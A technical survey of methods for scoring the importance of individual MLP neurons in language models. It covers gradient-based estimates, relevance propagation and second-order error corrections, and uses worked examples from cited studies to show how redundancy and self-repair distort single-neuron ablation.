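- the scores for a weighted sum of outputs are the weighted sum of the scores.

Many methods have all four properties, and each averages gradients along some path or mixture of paths. The post adds a fifth property, sensible behaviour when a layer's coordinates are rotated, and sketches a proof that only the straight path has it.

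The fifth property is hard to justify for MLP neurons. Apollo Research defends it by arguing that hidden layers have no obvious special coordinates, but the activation function makes individual neurons special coordinates. Without this property, other paths are just as acceptable. Raising the neurons from their reference values one at a time and averaging over every order gives the Shapley value. In the example, the Shapley value would be 0.75 for neuron 1 and 0.25 for neuron 2.

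A commenter on the post also rejected completeness, arguing that no sensible method can have it. Someone replied that scores need some such constraint to count as attributions. Completeness is useful for dividing up credit, but the true losses from removing neurons one at a time don't have it. In the example, they add up to 0.5, half the loss from removing both neurons together.

The choice of baseline, the reference values a score compares against, is also unsettled. Zero and the dataset mean are both common. With means, the scores may not be consistent across layers, because feeding one layer's mean activations forward generally doesn't produce the next layer's means. Apollo Research reports no principled way to choose. But most of the difficulty goes away if the effect to be estimated is chosen first. A score meant to estimate mean ablation should use means, and one meant to estimate patching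 should use values from the matched input.

### Conductance

The score that Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan introduced, conductance, changes the model's input instead of setting neurons directly. It moves the input from a reference $x'$ to the actual $x$, lets every neuron respond, and adds up the part of the output change that passes through neuron $i$:

$$\text{Cond}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{d h_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial m}{\partial h_i}\big(x^{(k)}\big)\,\Big[h_i\big(x^{(k)}\big) - h_i\big(x^{(k-1)}\big)\Big]$$

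Here $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ of $n$ steps. The reference values are the neurons' activations on $x'$, so nobody has to choose them separately.

Arora and colleagues note that a popular method for language models resembles conductance but averages the gradient and then multiplies it by the neuron's total change. This works only if the activation changes at a steady rate. Suppose the output is $m = h^2$ and the activation follows $h = \alpha^2$ as the input moves from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$. Conductance gives 1, the true change in output, but the popular method gives 2/3 because it puts too much weight on the early steps, where the gradient is small and the activation has barely moved.

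Conductance is complete over a set of neurons if every path from input to output crosses that set exactly once. A single MLP layer of a transformer doesn't meet this condition, because the residual stream carries information past it. Adding the scores from all layers doesn't work either, because it counts a change twice when the change passes through two neurons in turn.

### Reading a neuron's effect from its output weights

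A cheaper score, direct logit attribution, requires no gradient at all. It counts only what the neuron's output vector adds directly to the logits. If $U_y$ is the column for token $y$ of the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, the neuron's direct contribution to the difference between the logits of $y$ and $y'$ is

$$\text{DLA}_i = \frac{h_i}{s}\; w_{\text{out},i} \cdot (U_y - U_{y'})$$

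where $s$ is the scale by which the model divides the residual stream just before the final matrix. The score holds $s$ at its value on the prompt. Unlike activation size times output length, it takes account of the direction in which the neuron writes.

The direct contribution is nearly the whole effect for a last-layer neuron at the position where the model makes its prediction. For other neurons, it leaves out how later layers respond. It is always zero at earlier token positions, because a neuron there can affect the prediction only through attention.

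Direct logit attribution would miss many of the neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement. On sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", many of the high-scoring neurons act at "secretaries", in layers 12 to 25 of Llama's 32. One in layer 19 responds to plural subjects. Direct logit attribution would give all of these neurons a score of zero and find only those that act at "cars", where the model is about to produce the verb.

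### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation also works backwards from the output, but it replaces the ordinary gradient with rules that share out a fixed total. In the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), if $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ contributes to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the relevance of that unit, then

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j$$

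A unit with a relevance of 2 that receives 3 from one neuron and 1 from another passes back 1.5 and 0.5.

Transformers need extra rules for attention, normalisation and gated MLPs. AttnLRP, a version from 2024, passes relevance back through the softmax that sets the attention weights. RelP, short for relevance patching, instead holds those weights fixed. It leaves the forward pass alone and changes the backward pass as follows:

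| Operation | What the backward pass does |
|---|---|
| Attention, $\sum_k A_k v_k$ | treats the weights $A_k$ as constants |
| Normalisation, $x/s$ | treats the scale $s$ as a constant |
| SiLU activation, $x\,\sigma(x)$ | treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant |
| Product of two signals in a gated MLP | halves the gradient |

The score is then $(h - r)$ times this modified gradient, from a single backward pass.

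The rule for SiLU shows why this can help. SiLU reaches its minimum of −0.28 at $x = -1.28$. Setting $x$ to zero from there would raise the output to 0, but the gradient at the minimum is zero, so an estimate from the ordinary gradient would be zero too. Holding $\sigma(x)$ constant makes the slope equal to the output divided by the input, which gives exactly the right change.

The halving rule keeps the total from growing. If a gated MLP multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6, multiplying each input by its gradient and adding the results gives $2 \times 3 + 3 \times 2 = 12$, twice the output. Halving each term brings the total back to 6. Arora and colleagues use this argument to prove that RelP is complete for this architecture without integration.

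RelP still only approximates the effect of ablation. Because it holds attention weights constant, it leaves out any effect a neuron has by changing where a later attention head attends. A neuron that acts mainly this way can have a score close to zero even though ablating it has a large effect.

Arora and colleagues compared RelP with integrated gradients on the agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B. RelP gave better circuits in almost all settings and used one backward pass instead of 10. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features, and RelP closed that gap. RelP also did better when the researchers had no matched sentences for scoring and used zero as the reference value.

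In Gemma 2 2B, Arora and colleagues also found the hundredfold reduction from scoring neurons instead of the MLP block's output coordinates. In Llama, neuron scores were more spread out and more extreme than output coordinate scores, so a few high-scoring neurons could account for more of the behaviour. The highest-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers, while the top neurons were distributed more evenly through the model.

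These tests evaluate the set of neurons a score selects, so they don't show that RelP estimates each neuron's ablation effect more accurately. RelP's advantage may also be specific to neurons. Arora and colleagues ran RelP on a public benchmark of circuits made from whole attention heads and MLP blocks. On this benchmark, 0 is perfect and random selection gets 0.74. RelP averaged 0.08, the same as plain attribution patching, and a version of integrated gradients averaged 0.10.

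On 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", RelP gave a high score to a neuron in layer 23 that responds to phrases about state capitals. Rescaling that neuron's activation alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the questions, which is a more direct check of the score. In the same case study, using zero as the reference value caused 12 always-active neurons to appear in the circuits for every dataset, and Arora and colleagues had to remove them by hand.

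### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues studied when attribution patching gives a low score to a component that matters. They worried less about scores that are too high, because they used the scores only to choose which components to patch exactly. Exact patching reveals when a score was too high, but a component with a very low score may never be patched.

One cause of error is saturation, where the gradient is tiny because the output has levelled off. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens, and the weight on the first is $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. At $z = 8$, the weight is 0.9997 and the gradient is 0.0003. If a patch moves $z$ to 0, the weight falls by 0.5, but multiplying the gradient by the change in $z$ gives an estimated fall of only 0.003. One remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly after patching a query or key, the two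 vectors that determine $z$, and to use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

That remedy doesn't cover neurons, which affect queries and keys only indirectly. A neuron that acts through a saturated head in a later layer can still get a score near zero. Saturation can also occur when other neurons have the same effect, as in the four-neuron network.

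The other cause is cancellation between routes, which can turn a small error on one route into a large error in the total. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the second route by 10%, the estimate becomes $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, a tenth of the true value.

For this Kramár and colleagues introduced GradDrop. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer, and combines the estimates as

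$$\hat{c}_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat{I}_{i,\ell}\big|\right]$$

where $\hat{I}_{i,\ell}$ is the estimate for neuron $i$ with layer $\ell$ blocked. Blocking a layer that carries the negative route leaves the positive one visible, so the average no longer falls to nearly zero. GradDrop and the attention remedy together make up AtP\*, their improved form of attribution patching.

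However, GradDrop makes the score a worse measure of a neuron's total effect. If the neuron's effects along different routes really cancel, it should score zero, but GradDrop gives it a high score. This is acceptable when an exact test follows, but it would be a problem in a final ranking.

Kramár and colleagues experimented on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one test on neurons, they paired a prompt asking for Barcelona's country with one asking for Beijing's and counted how many forward passes each method needed to find and confirm the most important neurons. Attribution patching needed fewer than testing neurons in random order, patching them in blocks or patching random subsets. It was only somewhat less effective on a pair of unrelated texts. GradDrop found the neurons that attribution patching had missed most badly on the city prompts, but it helped less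 when the researchers averaged over many prompts, since cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt.

They also offer a way to check for missed neurons without testing each one. It patches random subsets of the low-scoring neurons and, for each neuron, compares the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test then puts an upper limit on how large any missed effect is likely to be. The method assumes that neurons' effects roughly add up, so it is least reliable where neurons interact strongly.

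### Estimating the error with a second derivative

Zhang and Wang treat these failures as cases of one general error. They write $\delta$ for the change in activation, from $a$ to $a + \delta$, and measure the resulting change in output, which is the ablation effect with its sign reversed. The true change is $\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$ and the gradient estimate is $\hat\Delta = \nabla M \cdot \delta$. Taylor's theorem gives the difference:

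$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \tfrac{1}{6}L_3\lVert\delta\rVert^3$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes, and $L_3$ limits how quickly $H$ changes between the two activations. The first term is usually the larger one for small changes. Adding it to the estimate gives the corrected version, $\hat\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$. Comparing its size with the original estimate gives a reliability score:

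$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

Despite its name, a low value is good. It means that the gradient hardly changes along the way.

If $M(a) = a^2$ and $a$ moves from 1 to 0, then $\delta = -1$ and the true change in $M$ is −1. The gradient at $a = 1$ is 2, so the first-order estimate is −2, twice the true size. The second derivative is 2, so the second-order correction is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times (-1)^2 = 1$. Adding it gives −1, which matches the true change. The reliability score is $2/(2 \times 2) = 0.5$, meaning that the first-order error is half as large as the first-order estimate.

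The correction is exact in that example because $a^2$ has no higher-order terms. With $M(a) = a^3$, the true change is still −1, but the first-order estimate is −3 and the corrected one is 0. Zhang and Wang split the change into $K$ equal steps and correct each one separately, which reduces the upper limit on the remaining error by a factor of $K^2$. Two steps give −0.75 here, so the error falls from 1 to 0.25.

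Even the corrected estimate fails when saturation is severe. In the attention example, where $z$ moves from 8 to 0 and the weight falls by 0.5, the second-order estimate of the fall is only 0.013. The reliability score is about 4, which is high enough to show clearly that the estimate is unreliable. If the output is perfectly flat at the starting point, as in the four-neuron network, both derivatives are zero and the correction changes nothing.

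Computing the correction doesn't require the whole matrix $H$, only the product $H\delta$, which a second backward pass supplies. To keep the cost low, Zhang and Wang describe taking one such product for all components together and reading off each component's part. That part is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i\sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j \qquad\text{rather than}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,H_{ii}\,\delta_i^2$$

so it includes interactions with every other component that changes. Suppose $M = a_1 a_2$ and both activations start at 1 and have replacements of 0. Replacing $a_1$ alone changes the output by −1, and the plain gradient estimate is already exactly −1. The shared product adds 0.5 and makes it wrong. A separate product for each component avoids this, but one exact patch would then be cheaper.

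### Local and network curvature

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component, and not from the component's own activation function. For a neuron with input $z$ and output $a = g(z)$, the second derivative has a part from each:

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = M'(a)\,g''(z) + M''(a)\,g'(z)^2$$

The first part of the expression comes from the curvature of the activation function, and the second from the curvature of the later network. Across three models, the whole expression was 2 to 66 times as large as $g''(z)$ alone, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with $g''(z)$ alone gave errors above 750%.

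This shows that $g''(z)$ is useless by itself, but it doesn't show that the activation function contributes little. The comparison leaves out $M'(a)$, which differs from neuron to neuron, so the correlation could be weak even if all the error were local. Their own error measurements are more informative. They give median relative errors for gradient estimates before and after the second-order correction:

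| Component | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, before the activation function | Pythia 410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neurons, before the activation function | Pythia 2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% |
| Neurons, after the activation function | Pythia 410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Neurons, after the activation function | Pythia 2.8B | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Attention heads | Pythia 410M | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Attention heads | GPT-2 small | 5.1% | 1.3% |
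| Attention heads | Gemma 2 2B | 7.4% | 0.8% |

The two kinds of neuron measurement differ only in the activation function, and the error is about six to eight times as large when the estimate has to pass through it. For MLP neurons, the curve of the activation function therefore seems to be the main source of error, and taking the gradient after that function removes most of the error without extra computation. Zhang and Wang recommend plain attribution patching for neurons measured after the activation function.

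The median error can be low even when errors are large for the components that matter most. For attention heads, Zhang and Wang also measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. It was 18.1% in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification and 53.2% in Llama 3.1 8B on factual recall. Five-step correction reduced the first to 3.0% but the second only to 48.7%. In Pythia 410M, the one-step correction overshot and raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%. They don't report this measure for neurons after the activation function, so the 4% to 6% in the table may understate the error for a top-k set.

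Such an error made attribution patching rank one head in GPT-2 small 27th of 144, when its true effect was the seventh largest. The estimated effect was 0.174 and the true effect was 0.765. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the 0.3 that Zhang and Wang suggest as a warning level.

Applied to all components, the reliability score catches most of the badly wrong estimates but also flags many others. In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had estimates that far off. The score worked much better once Zhang and Wang excluded the components with the smallest effects or the smallest changes in activation.

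### Checking a sample exactly

The most direct evidence on neurons in larger models comes from a follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), which compared gradient estimates with exact patching of MLP neurons in models of 9 to 32 billion parameters. On a single prompt, the errors of many neurons had the same sign, so exact measurements of a small sample could reveal a shared error and be used to correct the other estimates.

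Their method exactly measures 256 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer of Gemma 2 9B. It chooses some of them evenly across the range from the lowest estimates to the highest, and uses the median error in this sample to correct the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. The remaining measurements go to the neurons with the largest estimates. Compared with using the same running time only to check the largest estimates, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% in Gemma and 14% to 18% in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. It also beat second-order correction and integrated gradients at the settings they tested.

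The sample used for the correction has to be representative, because neurons with large estimates have errors unlike those of the majority. When Zhang and colleagues instead computed the correction from the neurons with the largest estimates, the average error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on indirect object identification in Gemma.

The improvement affects the size of the scores more than their order. Adding the same number to every unmeasured neuron's score leaves their signed ranking unchanged, and both methods already found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects. For someone who only wants a short list, gradient scores followed by exact checks of the top candidates may be enough.

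The number of checks needed depends heavily on the task. Zhang and colleagues checked the largest estimates in a Gemma layer first. Reducing the layer's total error to 1% of the total effect took 32 exact measurements for subject-verb agreement, 2,416 for indirect object identification and 5,664 for factual completion. A gradient score that works well on subject-verb agreement, the usual test case for neuron circuits, could therefore be much less accurate on factual recall.

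Their timings also suggest that exact scores are faster to compute than the number of forward passes implies. The 5,664 measurements took 22 seconds and the 2,416 took 16 seconds, on prompts of different lengths. At those speeds, patching every neuron in all 42 layers of Gemma would take roughly 40 to 70 minutes per prompt. That is too slow for thousands of prompts, but quick enough to check a fast score on a few dozen before relying on it.

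## What if several neurons do the same job?

In the four-neuron network, removing just one of the two duplicate neurons did not reduce the output, but removing both eliminated most of it. This kind of redundancy makes scores disagree even when they contain no estimation error.

The number of duplicates matters too. Suppose any one of $n$ neurons is enough to add $v$ to the output, and one other neuron adds $c$ on its own.

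| What the score measures | Each of the $n$ copies | The lone neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing it alone | 0 | $c$ |
| Gain from adding it to an empty network | $v$ | $c$ |
| Shapley value | $v/n$ | $c$ |

If $v = 1$ and $c = 0.3$, removing neurons one at a time ranks the lone neuron first, while adding them one at a time ranks the copies first. The Shapley value ranks the copies first when there are two or three, but with four, each copy scores only 0.25 and ranks below the lone neuron. A neuron's score can therefore fall because training produced another copy of it, even if what the neuron does hasn't changed.

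### Necessity and sufficiency

A neuron is necessary for a behaviour if removing it breaks the behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when that neuron is the only one left. The same definitions work for groups, as long as one says what "the only one left" refers to. Let $U$ be the set of neurons under study, such as all the MLP neurons in certain layers, and let $C$ be a group inside it. If $p_x$ is the model's normal next-token distribution and $p_x^{-A}$ is the distribution after removing a set $A$, then

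$$\text{Nec}(C) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_x \,\|\, p_x^{-C}\big) \qquad\qquad \text{Suff}(C) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_x \,\|\, p_x^{-(U \setminus C)}\big)$$

A necessary group has a high Nec. A sufficient group has a low Suff, because the prediction hardly changes when the rest of $U$ is removed.

A test of sufficiency also requires confirming that removing all of $U$ changes the prediction. If it doesn't, any group inside $U$ will pass, even an empty one.

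A group of neurons can be necessary even if no single neuron in it is, as with the copies in the table. A group that passes both tests usually still passes if you add a hundred idle neurons, so the tests alone don't identify the smallest group.

### Choosing a word after "an"

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* used these tests to look for groups of neurons that work together in Llama 3.1 8B. On each of about ten million prompts, its method scores every neuron by the absolute value of its activation times its gradient and keeps the top five in each layer. It links neurons that are kept on the same prompts more often than their separate frequencies predict, and a clustering algorithm then divides the linked neurons into communities. Because the method ranks neurons within each layer, it can keep a neuron with a small score, which probably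 helps it find redundant neurons.

For the tests, $U$ is the set of MLP neurons in some or all of the layers that a community occupies. A few "always on" neurons, which appear on the list for more than 20% of prompts, stay in place. To pass, a community must have a Nec of at least 0.7 and a Suff of at most 0.2, and removing $U$ must cause a KL divergence of at least 0.7. On 10.3% of new prompts, some community of at most 128 neurons passed for at least one layer, compared with about 3% for communities with shuffled members. Only 3.3% of prompts had a community that passed for 12 or more layers at once.

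One community has six neurons in six layers between layer 2 and layer 14. It makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction is "essential", and without the community it is "crucial". On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping only those six and four always-on neurons, and removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers, gave 0.053. Removing everything in those layers except the always-on neurons gave 3.15, less than removing the six alone, possibly because the neurons that remain when only the six are removed still push towards particular words, and nothing stops them from pushing towards the wrong ones.

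The study then tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the community had already passed. L14:11888 means neuron 11888 in layer 14.

| Community neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.07 |
| L5:3846 and L12:14182 | about 0.2 |
| All except L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.65 |
| L14:11888 alone | 0.68 |
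| All except L14:11888, L5:3846 and L12:14182 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Adding L14:11888 lowers the divergence by 3.88 when no other member is present, but by at most 0.01 when the other five are. Both effects are exact and measured on the same prompts. A ranking based on single removals would put all six neurons near the bottom, while one based on keeping one neuron at a time would put L14:11888 at the top.

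These numbers come from a model with the other MLP neurons in the six layers already removed. They measure how far the members can compensate for one another, but not the effect of removing one from the intact model. The study chose prompts on which the community passed, which partly guarantees the low value for all six and the high value for none, so the main finding is the values in between.

Another community depends heavily on a single neuron. Its seven neurons, in layers 23 to 27, copy a name from earlier in the prompt, such as the "Delta" of a file called Delta.exe. In the same kind of test, removing L23:6134 alone raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so removing neurons one at a time would identify it. Nobody can tell in advance which kind of group a behaviour depends on, so a low single-removal score is weak evidence that a neuron is unimportant.

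### Self-repair

The copies described so far do the same job whether or not another copy is removed. A later part of the network can also change what it does because an earlier part is missing, which is called self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They compared each layer's direct effect on the top token's logit, as in direct logit attribution, with its total effect on that logit, measured by resample ablation. They expected the total effect to be at least as large, since removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it, but it was usually smaller on the 1,209 factual prompts they tested.

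Later layers compensated for a removed attention layer in two ways. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, which the researchers called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some late MLP layers, which normally push the top token's logit down, also pushed it down less when the attention layer that had raised it was gone. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Measured by removal, a layer that directly adds 1 to the logit would then appear to add only about 0.3.

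A small model shows why ablation can't tell the two responses apart. Let a component $x$ have the value $u$, and let the output be

$$y = x + f(x, u), \qquad f_{\text{erasure}} = -x, \qquad f_{\text{repair}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $u = 2$, erasure gives $2 - 2 = 0$ in the intact model and $0 - 0 = 0$ after setting $x$ to zero. Repair gives $2 + 0 = 2$ in the intact model and $0 + 2 = 2$ afterwards. Ablation shows no effect in either case, even though the component's signal never reaches the output under erasure and the component supplies the intact model's whole output under repair.

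Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same thing in single attention heads and on ordinary text. They measure it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

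Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was incomplete, and for a single head it varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

Part of this comes from normalisation, the final division of the residual stream by its scale. If $S$ is the scale in the intact model and $S'$ is the scale after the ablation, then with no other later components involved,

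$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so normalisation divides by less and scales up everything that remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head directly adds 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough indication. There is no obvious reason why neurons would be exempt, because for a small component the direct effect and the change in scale shrink roughly in proportion.

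Some of the rest comes from individual MLP neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the neuron no longer has anything to cancel. In Llama 7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt. In Pythia 160M, on the tokens where repair was greatest, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors to the repair more than 16% of the time.

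More recent work suggests that this kind of cancelling happens all the time. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, ran ordinary text through models from seven families without removing anything. In five families, including Llama 3, the vector each layer added tended to partly oppose the one the previous layer had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they varied the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. If so, removing part of a layer's contribution also removes the next layer's correction of it, and some apparent self-repair is just the loss of that correction. GPT-2 and Phi models didn't show the pattern, so self-repair in GPT-2 may have a different explanation.

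None of these three studies removed single neurons and measured the repair, so applying their results to neuron scores is an extrapolation, but the consequences are fairly clear. Single-neuron ablation will understate the contribution of neurons with a backup, by an amount that depends on the prompt. Direct logit attribution may overstate a neuron's contribution, because it doesn't subtract what the next layer undoes. Rushing and Nanda also point out that the "true effect" of a fully repaired component isn't obvious. It is zero for someone deciding whether to delete the component, but not for someone asking how the intact model produced its output.

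They are less worried about short lists of important components. A few components matter far more than the rest, so these will usually stay near the top even if their scores are too low by a large proportion. Components near the cut-off and those with a complete backup are at greater risk of being missed.

Self-repair also affects how to interpret the "an" experiment. The study describes the six neurons as voting redundantly, which suggests that each makes its own contribution and that together they contribute more than is needed. But L14:11888 comes after the other five and might respond more strongly when one of them is removed. The KL divergences would look the same either way. Recording the later neurons' activations after removing an earlier one would show whether they compensate for its loss.

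### When gradients and ablation disagree

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) attributes a large disagreement between two importance rankings to redundancy. Ye trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of numbers, then tested them on lists longer than any in training. Each model had 20 components: 16 attention heads and 4 MLP blocks. One ranking scored each component by the size of the loss gradient with respect to its weights, and the other by the drop in accuracy after replacing its output with the mean output.

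The rank correlation between them averaged 0.72 on reversal and 0.27 on sorting. Across ten sorting models that differed only in their random seed, it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Using zeros instead of means gave 0.73 and 0.34, so the choice of replacement doesn't explain the gap.

Ye calls a component a Gradient Bloat if it ranks at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation, and a Hidden Hero if the reverse is true. On sorting, removing one Bloat lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while removing all of a model's Bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage expected from the individual results, but that figure compares the joint loss with the loss from a single component rather than with the sum of the separate losses. Each model had about 3.5 Bloat heads on average, so if the joint test removed all of them, the separate losses would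 add up to about 11 points. The joint loss is about four times that, which is still strong evidence of redundancy.

It is also unclear which ranking was wrong. Ye treats ablation as the correct measure and the gradient as mistaken where the two disagree. Yet on sorting, removing the top two Bloats lowered performance by an average of 25.4 points, though this varied widely between models, while removing the top two Hidden Heroes lowered it by 13.9. The gradient ranking had identified components that mattered together, which ablating one component at a time had missed.

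The study is weak evidence of how well the fast scores for neurons work. Its gradient measures sensitivity to a change in weights, whereas attribution patching and its relatives estimate the effect of changing an activation. Redundancy can also shift a gradient score in the opposite direction, as in the four-neuron network, where the duplicates had a gradient of zero. The study also covered only 20 components in a four-layer model, while a trained language model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons.

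### Averaging over many groups

Scores can account for joint effects by testing neurons in many combinations. A complete test of $n$ neurons covers all $2^n$ subsets, which takes 64 runs per prompt for the "an" community and is infeasible for a whole model. The Shapley value averages each neuron's results across all the subsets, and sampling can estimate that average.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, did this for image classifiers, where the units were convolutional filters. Their estimator rests on writing the Shapley value as

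$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[V(S_\pi^i \cup \{i\}) - V(S_\pi^i)\big]$$

where $\pi$ is a random order of the filters, $S_\pi^i$ is the set that comes before filter $i$, and $V$ is the network's performance with only the given filters working. In practice, they start from the full network, remove filters one after another in a random order, and record the loss at each removal. Averaging a filter's losses over many orders gives its estimated value.

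They save time in two ways. Once removing filters has made performance collapse, they stop and count the remaining contributions as zero. They also stop sampling a filter once its confidence interval shows clearly whether it belongs in the top $k$. In a network with 2,976 filters, the second method cut the samples needed for most filters from around 100,000 to under 10,000, and the values with and without it had a rank correlation of 0.988. The first method cut the computation by roughly another factor of ten.

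The highest-scoring filters mattered as a group. Replacing the top 10 of the 17,216 filters in Inception-v3 with their means reduced its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and replacing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Replacing 20 random filters made no difference.

This much computation is much harder to justify for a language model. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, so removing them all one at a time in one random order takes 458,752 forward passes, and 10,000 orders would take about 4.6 billion for a single prompt. Even 1,000 orders would take 1,000 times as many passes as removing each neuron once.

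If a model breaks easily, the Shapley value can also undervalue redundant neurons nearly as badly as single removal does, even with perfect sampling. Suppose a network fails completely once a random tenth of its neurons are gone. A lone neuron worth 0.3 is removed before the failure in 10% of orders, so its Shapley value is about 0.03. A neuron with one copy gets credit only when its copy is already gone and the network still works. Both copies fall in the first tenth of the order in about 1% of cases, and each is the second to go in half of those, so if the pair is worth 1, each copy gets about 0.005. In a sturdier network, each copy would have scored 0.5 and ranked above the lone neuron.

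Both difficulties are smaller for a short list of neurons. Once a faster score has found a group of six candidates, 64 runs per prompt give their exact Shapley values for a given state of the rest of the model.

### Learned masks

Another approach is to search directly for a set of components that preserves the behaviour. A learned mask gives each component a weight between 0 and 1, which sets the mix of its own activation and its activation on a matched input. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together. Older methods add a penalty for every component they keep. The penalty needs careful tuning, and each circuit size needs a separate mask.

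Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, do without the penalty. Their method learns a score $s_i$ for each component. At each training step it draws a random budget $k$ and sets the mask to

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \text{with } c_k \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i \alpha_i = k$$

It runs the model with that mask, measures how much the behaviour has degraded, and adjusts the scores. With three components scoring 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives weights of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every weight rises with the budget, so each smaller circuit is contained in the larger ones, and a single training run ranks all the components.

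The method is closely related to gradient scores. Arora and colleagues prove that a single step of plain gradient descent gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients. With further training, the scores come to depend on what the other components are doing. They also cite a theorem showing that a score that is both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients, may sometimes do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to local changes. The theorem doesn't apply to the learned scores because only their order matters and they don't have to add up to a particular total.

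When the paper appeared, the method led the public leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, scoring 5.6 on connections between components against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark also covers whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Arora and colleagues added tests on single MLP neurons and sparse autoencoder features, which they ran only on Llama 3.1 8B, for subject-verb agreement and arithmetic.

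The benchmark divides a circuit's logit difference by the full model's and averages the result over circuit sizes, so a circuit that matched the model exactly at every size would score about 1. The score of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. This can happen when circuits leave out components that reduce the model's preference for the right answer, even though those components are part of how the model works. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate it, so they add a measure of how often small circuits still favour the right answer. On this second measure, their method beats integrated gradients or comes close behind it, depending on the type of component. Drawing small budgets more often puts their method ahead but lowers the benchmark score somewhat.

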